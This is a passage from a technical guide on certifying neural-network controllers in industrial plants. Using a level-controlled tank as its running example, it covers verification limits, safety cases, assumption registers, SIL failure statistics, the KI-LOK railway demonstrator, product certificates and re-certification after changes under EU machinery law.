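Process plants have difficulties that these models omit, such as sticking valves and slow transport through pipes. If engineers directly model a 60 s delay in a loop with a one-second cycle, they add 60 past values to the state, which is five times as many variables as the largest system in the comparison has.

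A simple model is acceptable if its bounds contain everything the real plant does. The tank's model is crude, but as long as the inflow stays below 0.02 m³/s, the level can rise no faster than 1 cm/s, however the inlet pipe behaves. If a precise equation has no error bound, an assessor has nothing to check against the plant.

### Cameras and the missing specification

Nobody can specify the property that matters for a network that detects people, because "if the image shows a person, report a person" cannot be translated into ranges of pixel values. Researchers instead verify that small changes to one particular photograph do not change the network's answer.

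Proving that an image classifier is stable under even small pixel changes is difficult. One network in the 2026 competition correctly classifies 83.5% of its test images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, but it is both correct and provably stable on only 66% when each pixel can change by up to two brightness steps out of 255. A shadow or a wet lens changes an image far more than that. Another benchmark covers camera movement, but only by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

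A more promising approach puts a second network, an image generator, in front of the controller. In one benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands, and the property being verified can refer to the aircraft's position. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover snow if the generator cannot produce images of snow. For camera-based safety functions, the evidence will therefore have to come mainly from testing.

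### Sizes within reach

Proofs about the network alone are realistic for a controller with about five physical inputs and a few hundred neurons, and they often finish within minutes. This covers many single control loops and small units such as the tank. Neural certificates are realistic for roughly two to six state variables, enough for one vessel or a few coupled ones. Proofs about the network and plant together over a limited time have reached 12 state variables and about 200 neurons, but at that size some tools already fail to finish.

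A distillation column with 40 trays and two variables per tray has 80 state variables, far more than any of the closed-loop results handled. For such a plant, engineers can still verify properties of the network alone, for example that it never opens the steam valve further when the pressure reading rises. They then need either a separate argument that these properties keep the column safe or a conventional safety system to protect it.

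Some of a network's size is avoidable. A controller that receives 50 measurements because they were available may work almost as well with six, and the smaller network is much easier to verify. An engineer can also let the large network propose set points while a small, verified network operates the valve.

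## Assembling the evidence for an assessor

An assessor has to judge whether the proofs, test records and plant model submitted for certification all describe the same plant and support the same claim. *Using Ontologies in Formal Developments Targeting Certification* (Brucker and Wolff, 2019) describes a failed attempt to certify PikeOS, a commercial operating system, with the help of 3,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proofs impressed the evaluator, but he found so many contradictions between the documents that he could not evaluate the system. Some informal definitions of the security goals did not fit the model, and the model of the implementation did not fit what the team had tested.

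Brucker and Wolff conclude that certification is mainly about tracing every requirement and assumption to evidence, which can include tests, informal arguments and expert opinion as well as proofs. Their software, Isabelle/DOF, keeps this material in one source document and rejects references to requirements that do not exist. For the tank, it could catch a test report that cites a deleted requirement, but it could not detect a poor test.

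The usual way to organise such evidence is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from one claim about the plant and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on something an assessor can examine.

### A safety case for the tank

The main claim for the tank could be: "While the tank fills with or heats a liquid on its approved list, the level exceeds 2.70 m less than once in a million hours." The claim is limited to filling and heating because the evidence covers only those uses, so cleaning needs a separate argument. It gives a frequency because valves and switches sometimes fail, so no evidence could show that the level will never exceed the limit.

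The argument below assumes that the owner has fitted the independent high-level switch and the second inlet valve.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Overfilling is the only way for liquid to spill over the rim | HAZOP and STPA records | The team may have missed an operating mode |
| Constraint | No liquid spills while the level is at or below 2.70 m | Tank drawing, trials with each liquid | Foam could rise higher than the trials showed |
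| Filter | Closing the valve above a reading of 2.62 m keeps the level within the limit, whatever the network commands | Induction proof, verified PLC code, tests on the actual PLC | An assumption behind the proof may be false |
| Fallback | The "close" command stops the inflow within 10 s | Timed closures | The valve may jam, and it has no position sensor |
| Independent trip | If the filter or first valve fails, the switch closes the second valve in time | Regular tests, failure data, a search of the plant model for shared parts | Someone may leave the switch disabled after a test |

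The learned controller has no row of its own because the filter's proof holds whatever the controller commands. The controller matters here only because it affects how often the filter and the trip have to act.

Writing the steps side by side shows that two of them conflict. If the second valve also needs 10 s to close, the level can rise 5 cm after the switch acts, so even a perfect switch has to act at 2.65 m. But the filter allows the level to peak at 2.70 m. Any fill at full inflow that the filter has to stop would therefore also trip the plant, unless liquid is leaving through the outlet. Lowering the filter's threshold from 2.62 m to 2.57 m removes the conflict. If the second valve closed in 2 s instead, the switch could act at 2.69 m, and the filter's threshold would need to drop by only 1 cm.

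Some doubts also affect several steps at once. Both valves are on the same inlet pipe, so a bypass around them would defeat all three layers of protection: the filter, the fallback and the trip. An assessor should therefore give the survey of the pipework more weight than extra precision in the valve's failure data.

The heater needs its own safety case, which nobody can finish until someone has measured the tank's maximum outflow.

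### An assumptions register

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. They found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. In simplified form, they link the two as follows. Let Ĝ be a guarantee about a model, A the assumptions, and G the corresponding guarantee about the real system. Then

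Ĝ and A ⇒ G.

If A is false, the proof of Ĝ is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to believe G.

Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions by subject, giving some more than one label. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although a wrong measurement can invalidate almost any guarantee. Papers about systems with neural networks rarely stated which properties of the network their guarantees relied on. The researchers acknowledge that their broad modelling label may have included some assumptions about sensors, and that authors leave things out to save space. The survey is therefore weak evidence about industrial practice, but a good guide to the assumptions people forget to write down.

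An assumption about sensing can be quite exact. The safety guarantee in one surveyed paper holds only if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. If at most two of any ten readings from the tank's gauge can be missing, the reading in use is never more than 3 s old, and the threshold drops from 2.62 m to 2.60 m.

When an assumption is based on samples, Li and colleagues recommend stating both the share of runs in which the guarantee holds and the confidence in that share. For example, if 299 timed closures of the tank's valve all take 10 s or less, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all closures do. But the filter's proof holds only if every closure finishes in time, so the tank needs another safeguard for the remaining 1%.

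A register records each assumption with its evidence, a monitor that would reveal its failure, and a response. Part of the tank's register could look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow is at most 0.02 m³/s | Pump data, timed fills | Level rises faster than 1 cm/s, after allowing for gauge error | Close both valves and recalculate the threshold |
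| Liquid enters only through the two valves | Dated survey of the pipework | Level rises with both valves shut | Stop the supply pump |
| The gauge is within 2 cm of the true level | Calibration record | Comparison with a second gauge | Close the inlet and switch off the heater |
| The first valve shuts within 10 s | Timed closures | Position sensor, still to be fitted | Close the second valve |
| The level is safe when the controller starts | Start-up test | Valve confirmed shut and reading at most 2.68 m | Keep the inlet shut until the level falls |
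| The liquid arrives close to its final temperature | Recipe | Thermometer on the inlet pipe | Lower the threshold to allow for expansion |
| The gauge and the high-level switch share no parts | Wiring drawings, search of the plant model | None during operation; repeat the search after any wiring work | Stop filling until someone separates them |
| The PLC runs the verified program | Build record | Checksum at each start | Refuse to start |

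The response column needs as much thought as the monitor, because closing the valves is the right response to most of these failures but does nothing about a bypass.

A monitor also has to act in time. Without a position sensor, only the gauge could reveal a jammed valve. After a close command, the reading can rise 9 cm even if the valve works, with 5 cm from the remaining inflow and 4 cm from gauge error. If the command came at 2.62 m, the liquid would be at about the limit before a simple check of the rise could prove that the valve had failed, and the second valve would still have to close.

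### Questions about the model, the code and the tools

The register covers only the plant, so an assessor also has to examine whatever produced the evidence. The assessor can learn a lot by asking the supplier to make a check fail.

| Item | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Do its bounds contain everything the real tank does? | Fills at the highest pump pressure and with the coldest liquid |
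| Plant model | Who decides whether it still fits the plant? | A named person and a date for the next review |
| Ontology | Can a missing fact make a check pass? | A run after someone deletes a known fact |
| Ontology | Which lists does it treat as complete? | A survey with a date and a boundary |
| Filter code | Does the PLC make the same comparison as the proof? | Tests on the device just below and just above the threshold |
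| Filter code | What happens if a reading is missing, invalid or in the wrong unit? | Tests with each fault |
| Sensors | How would anyone notice a plausible but false reading? | An independent measurement |
| Sensors | Who confirms that a switch works again after a test? | A signed record and an inspection of the switch |
| Verification tools | Do they find errors that someone has planted? | Results for designs known to be wrong |
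| Verification tools | Can another person repeat the run? | The exact network file, input ranges, tolerances and tool version |

Tool qualification means showing that a development tool is reliable enough for its job. IEC 61508 divides tools into three classes by how an error in the tool could affect the program. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool, such as a verifier, can miss an error in the program but cannot introduce one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that goes into the program directly or indirectly.

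A neural-network verifier used as evidence is a T2 tool, and its errors matter because other checks may not catch them. Most of the tools in the 2026 competition made at least one error. For the tank, one test is to run the verifier on the coarsely rounded heater network, which turns the heater on above 0.45 m. A verifier that accepts this network is unsuitable as evidence here. Running a second verifier that uses a different method also helps, though both tools can still be given the same incorrect specification.

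A tool's class depends on how engineers use its output. If a reasoner calculates a threshold that the PLC uses, the reasoner acts as a T3 tool, so an engineer should also calculate the threshold independently.

Suppliers advertise the qualifications of their tools. Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* reports that Neuron Smart Engineer, a development environment with AI support, is certified as T3-qualified and supports applications up to SIL 3. This is useful evidence about the tool, but it doesn't show that the thresholds the tool translates are correct.

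### Failure rates and hours of operation

The frequency in the tank's claim comes from how IEC 61508 grades safety functions. The standard limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act continuously or more than once a year, and the probability of failure each time they are needed for functions that act less often. The last two columns show how long a failure-free record must be to support a rate below the upper end of each hourly band.

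| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand | Hours without failure | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300 million | 34,200 |

A low failure rate is not enough for a high SIL. A certificate from TÜV IT for a Leuze sensor system lists about 5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for one function. That rate falls in the SIL 4 band, but the certificate gives SIL 2. The level also depends on the measures against systematic faults, as Klüver and colleagues explain.

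The hours in the table follow from a short calculation. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

This probability is 5% when λT = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were 3/T or higher, a record of T hours without a failure would therefore have a probability of at most 5%. This is what it means for the record to support a rate below about 3/T at 95% confidence. For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, T has to be 3 million hours, or about 342 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the same claim would need 4.7 million hours.

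One year of running one learned controller without a failure supports a claimed failure rate below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or three failures a year. That limit is 34 times the upper end of the SIL 1 band.

Running many units may not solve the problem. A hundred tanks collect 3 million hours in less than three and a half years, but the calculation assumes that these hours are independent, and all copies of a network share its systematic errors. The failure rate measures how often situations arise that trigger these errors. If all 100 tanks run the same recipe with the same liquid, they add many hours but few new situations. A change in the liquid's supplier could then cause failures in all of them in the same week.

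The operating hours must also come from conditions similar to future use, and someone must notice every dangerous failure. If the plant counts only spills, its record will omit dangerous commands that the trip corrected, and the network will appear safer than it is.

Retraining can void the count of operating hours because a network with new weights is a different controller, and the old record does not bound its error rate. If the owner retrains the network every month, each version runs for only about 730 hours on one tank. Even with no failures, a record that short cannot rule out a rate of one dangerous failure every ten days.

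A conventional safety function makes the task much easier. Suppose the tank's independent trip fails on one demand in 100, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. To keep overflows below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the level may then reach the trip point up to 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or about once in 14 months. Supporting this rate takes 30,000 hours of operation without the level reaching the trip point, which ten comparable tanks collect in just over four months.

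This calculation is valid only if the cause of the demand does not also disable the trip. With the filter in place, the remaining demands come from failed gauges, failed valves and false assumptions. Engineers have useful failure statistics for at least the hardware.

### The KI-LOK railway demonstrator

Building such a case is harder when the AI has to interpret images. KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI in trains, tried to build one for a locomotive that must obey signals in a shunting yard. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach et al., 2024) describes a demonstrator that connects a real image-recognition network to a formal model of the steering system.

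The model uses the B method, a mathematical notation with a long record in railway software. The team had already verified the steering system on the assumption that the perception system makes no mistakes. Because the perception network does make mistakes, they added two checks. A safety shield contains the positions of all signals and stops the train if the network finds no signal where there should be one. For each signal it reports, the network also gives a certificate checker the image, the location and the type of sign, which together form the "certificate". The checker tests the reported signal with ordinary image-processing code and rejects it if it cannot confirm it.

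In *Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025), the stop sign and two signs that permit movement show the same pair of semicircles at different angles. The checker cuts the reported sign out of the image, looks for two separate shapes with similar areas and angles, and compares their angle with the one expected for that sign.

The test used 45,472 generated images containing 74,935 signs. For the smallest of three networks, the checker reduced false or misclassified detections from 17,440 to 1. It also rejected 7,661 correct detections, so the share of all signs correctly recognised fell from 54% to 44%. The published recall values, 0.71 and 0.66, are higher, apparently because they leave out signs that the network misclassified or the checker rejected.

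On its own, the checker appears to clearly improve safety, but it also leads to more missed signs. Gruteser and colleagues tested it together with the shield in 500 simulated runs for each arrangement. A run counted as safe if it ended without a safety-critical situation.

| Arrangement | Safe runs | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no checker | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
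| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield, and checker for all signs except stop signs | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The 100% in the first row means little, because the train stopped at the first stop signal that the network wrongly reported and never got any further. Among the arrangements that let the train move, adding the full checker to the shield reduced safety by almost 20 percentage points, a difference too large to be chance in 500 runs.

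The team traced the cause through the recorded runs. Sometimes the network correctly recognised a signal that permitted movement, and the signal then changed back to "stop". The shield no longer applied because the train had already detected a signal at that position, so if the checker rejected the correct detection of the stop signal, the train ran past it. The fourth row supports this explanation, since exempting stop signs from the checker restored most of the lost safety. A safety case therefore needs tests of the combined system as well as evidence for each part.

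Roßbach and Leuschel call full certification under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, "currently out of reach". One reason is that AI models typically make too many errors to meet the tolerable hazard rate that railways set for each function. In the demonstrator, even the best arrangement that moved the train had a safety-critical situation in more than one run in six.

The evidence also has gaps. Nobody has yet formally verified the checker or the image-processing library it uses. Missed signals need other measures, and the shield did not catch all of them. The images were also unlike those from a real journey. For the checker's tests, the researchers pasted signs onto video frames, and the demonstrator picked random frames that matched the state of the formal model.

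Even a verified checker could accept an image that doesn't show the reported sign. A proof could establish that every accepted image contains two shapes at the required angle, but one of the false detections met all of these conditions. Stricter tolerances would have rejected it, but they would probably have rejected more real signs too.

### What certificates for AI products cover

Some manufacturers already sell AI-based safety products with certificates, but the scope of a certificate matters more than its existence. IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a circular saw with a camera system that uses a neural network to detect hands near the blade. If the network detects a hand in the danger zone, the saw lowers the blade below the table within a fraction of a second. Each time the saw is started, the blade cannot turn until the system has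 recognised both of the operator's hands.

IFA tested the system with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions. According to the trade magazine Furniture Production, it also had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 m/s.

The system passed its type examination in 2022, but IFA classified it as an assistance system, not a protective device. A protective device must be proven to recognise all hands in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible for machine learning. The ordinary blade guard must therefore stay in place. The certificate, issued by the insurer for the wood and metal trades, covers the whole machine. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026), a press release from the manufacturer, calls the product the only certified AI- and camera-based safety assistance system for such saws. This is consistent with IFA's account, but a buyer who overlooks the word "assistance"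 could conclude that the AI replaces the guard.

The Czech company Invanta makes a stronger claim in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), which announces SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that detects people near machines and can stop the machines. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier and presents the sensor as a replacement for fences.

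If the certificate covers the network's recognition of people, this is an AI-based safety function at usage level A1 and an important precedent. Neither text includes a certificate number, the wording of the certified function or the conditions of use. The certificate could cover the whole path from image to stop signal, or it could leave the network's detection rate to conditions that the buyer has to meet. A buyer should ask for the certificate and the test report before removing a fence. SIL 1 may also be too low, since the machine's risk assessment can require SIL 2 or higher.

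A certificate for a more conventional sensor shows how precise the wording can be. Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers an ultrasonic sensor, rated as SIL 2 capable, that detects people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone. The safety function does not require the sensor to tell a person from a pallet, because it can respond to any sufficiently large object. This makes the claim much easier to test than one about recognising people.

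Certificates also come with conditions. The TÜV IT certificate is valid only if the user follows the instructions for position, installation, settings and validation, and the manufacturer must report even minor modifications. A certificate from TÜV SÜD (2026) for a Pilz product applies only to the sample that Pilz submitted for testing.

Other certificates and marks do not cover the safety of any product. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety Management System* certifies a development process at one site as capable of SIL 3 and expressly excludes any statement about the company's products. Valve World's *New TÜV SÜD test mark for Low-Risk AI* describes a voluntary mark for systems that have no legal testing requirement, such as AI that saves energy in automatic doors. A supplier of a learned controller could hold both and still have no evidence that the tank's level stays below 2.70 m.

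## Keeping the certification valid after changes

An assessor certifies a plant or product as it is on the day of the assessment, but plants and products keep changing. Crews replace pumps, valves wear, owners switch to new liquids and suppliers retrain their neural networks. Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be so expensive that people would start to avoid it, so someone has to work out which parts of the evidence the change affects and keep the rest.

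### A new pump

Suppose a crew fits the tank with a pump that can deliver 0.03 m³/s instead of 0.02. The level can now rise 1.5 cm/s, and the inflow during a full closure of the valve adds 7.5 cm. If the filter keeps its old threshold of 2.62 m, the level can reach

2.62 + 0.02 + 0.015 + 0.075 = 2.73 m.

The added terms are the gauge error, the rise in one control cycle and the rise while the valve closes. The threshold has to drop to 2.59 m to keep the level within 2.70 m. The proof no longer applies to this tank, even though the learned controller and the filter's code are unchanged.

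The independent high-level switch has the same problem. If the second valve takes 10 s to close, 2.65 m was low enough for the switch before, but with the new pump the level can reach 2.725 m after the switch acts. The filter and the switch share no parts, but engineers calculated both settings from the same inflow, so the new pump makes both wrong. The switch has to move down to 2.625 m. If the filter is to stop the level before it reaches the switch, the filter's threshold has to drop further, to 2.515 m.

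Writing the proof in symbols makes such changes cheaper. For a limit H, gauge error e, maximum inflow q, surface area A, cycle time T and closing time C, the threshold is

H − e − (q/A)(T + C/2).

The induction proof holds for any values of these quantities, so a new pump requires new measurements, a new calculation and a test of the PLC code, but no new proof. The measurements should include the valve's closing time, because a stronger pump may slow the valve down.

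### What to recheck and what may stand

| Change | Example at the tank | Recheck | May stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment | A larger pump | Inflow, closing time, both level settings, time limits for old readings | The proof in symbols, the gauge's calibration |
| Wear | The inlet valve takes 14 s to close | Closing time and the threshold, which falls to 2.60 m | Inflow, gauge error, proofs about the network alone |
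| Moved sensor | The gauge now sits near the inlet, where the surface is rougher | Gauge error, zero point, shared cables and cards | Pump and valve data |
| New product | A liquid that foams | Hazard study, foam and expansion trials, gauge error in foam | Wiring checks, proofs about the network alone |
| Retrained controller | New weights, same inputs | Proofs about the network, demand rate, operating record | The filter's proof, the independent trip |
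| Edited ontology | A valve added to the inventory | Query results, and every threshold or table generated from the model | Proofs and tests that use none of its output |

Each entry in the last column still needs a written reason. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* warns that a change can affect distant parts of the plant. For example, an overflow pipe sized for 0.02 m³/s can't carry the new pump's full flow. To help find such effects, an engineer can search the assumptions register for every entry that depends on the inflow.

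Rechecking a changed network can be much quicker than the first proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses parts of the old proof after further training has changed the weights slightly. In the best case, this took 0.16% of the original time, which would be about six seconds for a proof that took an hour. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the old proof to speed up branch and bound. For the tank's heater network, a tool that halves ranges calculates 15 bounds and ends with eight pieces. On a slightly changed network, it could start from those eight pieces and, if all of them pass, skip the other seven bounds. Both methods depend on the old and new networks behaving alike, so they save less time after retraining from scratch.

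Similar savings are possible when a plant expands. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) added new members to a system of trained controllers, kept the existing controllers and trained only locally. For a convoy in which only some vehicles drive themselves, verification took 61 seconds instead of 236.

### Linking the filter to the plant's models

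People forget to consult registers, so it would help if a change in one model updated everything that depends on it. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) treats the safety filter and the learned controller as two more models alongside those of the plant, and sets a condition for each.

The filter's parameters must agree with all the other models. If someone changes the braking force in the vehicle model, a rule recalculates the filter from the new value. The learned controller has no readable parameters to compare, so engineers judge it by its behaviour. With the filter running, it must achieve a minimum score on chosen measures, such as how often it reaches its goal. If it falls short, they fine-tune it, retrain it from scratch or redesign it.

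They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The filter kept the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. They trained five controllers on a vehicle with a mass of 1 and braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then varied each force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and ran every controller 100 times at each setting.

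With the old filter, the vehicle collided with obstacles, mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. The formula predicts this, since cutting the braking force from 2 to 0.5 quadruples the braking distance. Updating the filter eliminated the collisions at every setting, and the updated filter intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Fine-tuning the controllers for 200,000 steps, or retraining them for 2 million, helped them reach the goal more often when the accelerating force was high but made little difference in many other settings.

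Zero collisions in 500 runs would by itself show only that the collision rate at a setting is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But the simulation had no noise and the filter took its parameters directly from the simulator, so a correct filter should have prevented every collision. The result therefore mainly confirms that the update rule works. The test included no conflicting drawings or data sheets, because the simulator was the only other model. Stolz and colleagues think retraining may matter more for systems more complex than this vehicle.

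The method's most serious limit for a plant is that it responds only to changes that someone has entered in a model. Stolz and colleagues include wear among the changes they want to cover, but the vehicle model does not update when a brake wears. If a crew fits the larger pump and records nothing, every model of the tank still gives an inflow of 0.02 m³/s, so the models agree and the check passes.

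A plant should also restrict automatic updates to the tank's threshold. An update that lowers the threshold only reduces capacity somewhat, so it can take effect at once. An update that raises it should wait for a person's approval. For example, if someone enters an inflow of 0.002 m³/s by mistake, the formula gives a threshold of 2.674 m, and with the original pump the level could then reach 2.754 m.

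### Noticing changes that nobody recorded

The most direct way to find an unrecorded change is to compare the model's predictions with measurements. This reveals the larger pump within seconds, but smaller changes need longer measurements. With the outlet shut and the inlet fully open, the level should rise by 1.50 m in 150 s. Gauge error can alter the measured rise by at most 4 cm, so a single 150 s fill will reveal a pump that delivers 6% too much.

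A plant that logs wear can detect a problem months in advance. Suppose the valve closes in 9.0 s when new and slows by 0.1 s a month. It reaches the 10 s limit after ten months, so an alarm at 9.5 s leaves five months to replace it. Measuring the closing time requires a valve position sensor, which the tank still lacks.

Sensor drift shows up in averages before it shows up in single readings. Two gauges that are each accurate to 2 cm can differ by 4 cm while both are working correctly. But if their average difference moves from 0.5 to 2.5 cm over three months, at least one of them has probably drifted. If the same deposit builds up on both gauges, both can drift while the difference stays constant, so someone still has to dip the tank from time to time to check the level.

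The filter's interventions are easy to count but harder to interpret. If the filter normally acts four times a month, and these events are independent, chance alone would produce a month with ten or more about once in ten years. Someone should investigate such a month, but the cause may be harmless. In the vehicle tests, a lower mass or a higher accelerating force led to more interventions while performance stayed similar or improved. The median reward was a better sign of trouble, although a controller can earn a high reward in ways its designers did not intend. Stolz and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures suited to the task.

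A steady count of filter activations is weak evidence that nothing has changed. For example, a controller that always stops filling at 2.40 m may never trigger the filter, even if the crew has fitted a different pump.

### Releasing a retrained controller

The filter's proof still holds after retraining, but the new controller may trigger the filter and the trip more often, and it may have lost capabilities that the old one had. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes how retraining on different data can drastically change what a network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a controller retrained on a winter's data might handle warm liquid badly. The paper's method generates extra training data from the old certificates, so that the network is more likely to keep the properties they cover.

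A release procedure for the tank could look like this:

1. Freeze the weights, and record the version, the training data, the reason for retraining and a checksum of the file.
2. Confirm that the inputs, units and scaling are unchanged. If they are not, treat the network as a new controller.
3. Repeat the proofs about the network on the exact file that the plant will load.
4. Run the old test scenarios as well as the new ones, including past incidents.
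5. Feed live readings to the new version while the old one still controls the tank, and count the commands that the filter would have refused.
6. Let the new version fill the tank to a reduced level, such as 2.40 m, with the old version ready to take over.
7. Have someone who did not train the controller approve it for full use, and restart the count of operating hours.

If a proof fails, the controller goes back to training. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes a check in which a solver searches for a mathematical certificate while the trained parameters stay fixed. If the solver finds none, the next round of training can use the size of the violation as a penalty. The penalty makes a certificate more likely but does not guarantee one, so the retrained controller still has to pass the check.

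The trial at a reduced level is necessary because running the two versions side by side does not show the effects of the new version's commands. Returning to the old version is safe only if the plant has not changed since that version was released.

### Editing the ontology

Under closed-world reasoning, which treats missing facts as false, one new fact can reverse a verdict in either direction. Suppose a rule denies filling while the tank has a cleaning permit with no recorded closure. Recording the closure changes the verdict from "deny" to "permit". If someone records it for the wrong tank, the inlet valve can open while a worker is still inside.

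A new fact can also invalidate a permission. If an electrician records a bypass, the model no longer supports the conclusion that nothing else feeds the tank. The checker must then refuse later commands that depend on that conclusion and, if the inlet valve is already open because of it, send a command to close the valve.

Engineers can test some edits before anyone makes them. Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2025), in *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)*, give the example of a hospital that requires every address to have a house number but plans to delete its patients' house numbers. Their method rewrites the constraints to include the effect of the edit, then looks for valid data that the edit would make invalid. If no such data can exist, the edit is also safe for all future valid data, which is useful for edits that staff make every day. No program can settle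 this question for all of SHACL, but it is possible for restricted forms, and their prototype handled medium-sized sets of constraints.

This method shows that the data will still meet the constraints, but a verdict can change anyway. The mistaken permit closure could be perfectly valid data. Changes to the model therefore need a wider check:

1. Make the edit in a copy of the model, derive all the facts again, and check for contradictions.
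2. Validate the copy with SHACL.
3. Run every safety query on both versions, and list each verdict, threshold and table entry that differs.
4. Run the queries on stored examples of faulty plants, such as one where the gauge and the high-level switch share a card, and confirm that they still find the faults.
5. For each change from "deny" to "permit", have someone other than the editor check the new fact at the plant.
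6. Cancel any declaration that a list is complete if the edit concerns equipment within its boundary, until someone repeats the survey.
7. Release the result as one numbered version.

The faulty examples are there because deleting an axiom can disable a check without changing any verdict about the current plant. Facts that change by the minute, such as who is in a room, cannot go through all seven steps. Engineers can instead approve that type of edit once and restrict who or what may make it.

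### What functional-safety practice requires

The impact assessment is the established tool for managing change. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* says that every change to a safety system or a critical interface needs one, even if it seems unrelated to safety, because only the assessment can show whether it is. For example, new colours on an operator's screen can slow the response to an alarm that counts as part of the plant's protection. A competent person or team records the assessment, and an independent one approves it. If the change affects safety, work restarts at the first affected phase of the safety lifecycle, which for the larger pump is the hazard and risk assessment.

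HSE recommends written rules for deciding how much of a HAZOP to repeat, and wants someone other than the HAZOP chair to decide. The advice is sensible but old, and HSE cautions in *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* that it has not updated its guidance since the major-hazard regime began.

Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* adds that changes to a safety instrumented system must meet IEC 61511, and that plants must repeat functional safety assessments periodically. If a safety function is out of service while the hazard is present, other measures must cover the risk. For example, while a technician moves the tank's high-level switch, the simplest measure is to stop filling the tank.

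US rules for highly hazardous chemicals, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, require written procedures for managing changes but exempt "replacements in kind". An owner could easily mistake a retrained network for one, because it has the same inputs, outputs and file format as the old network. But it behaves differently, so the owner should not use the exemption.

### Substantial modification under EU law

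The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, has its own test for changes to machines. A physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if all of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
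- It therefore requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Except for private users who modify their own machines, anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. They must assess the machine's conformity, declare it on their sole responsibility, and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a production line, the duties cover only that machine. If the machine is on the regulation's strictest list, which includes machines with self-evolving safety functions, the conformity assessment must again involve a notified body.

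A change can invalidate a safety proof without being a substantial modification. The larger pump increases the risk of a spill, but lowering two settings adds no protective device. If the tank counts as a machine, the change is therefore probably non-substantial under the regulation's wording. It would probably be substantial if the owner also had to add a new switch and connect it to the safety control system. Retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start does not meet the first condition for a substantial modification, so a supplier has good reason to define permitted updates and their tests before the first sale.

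Some duties apply whether or not a modification is substantial. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The regulation forbids the machine or its operators to change settings or rules, including while the machine learns, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. The maker of a filter that raises its own threshold during operation would have to show that raising it cannot lead to a hazardous situation.

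According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 amendments moved machinery to the section of the AI Act's list where most duties take effect through the product law. The European Commission must add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements will apply from 2 August 2028. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine after that date may have to meet requirements that did not exist when its maker first assessed it.
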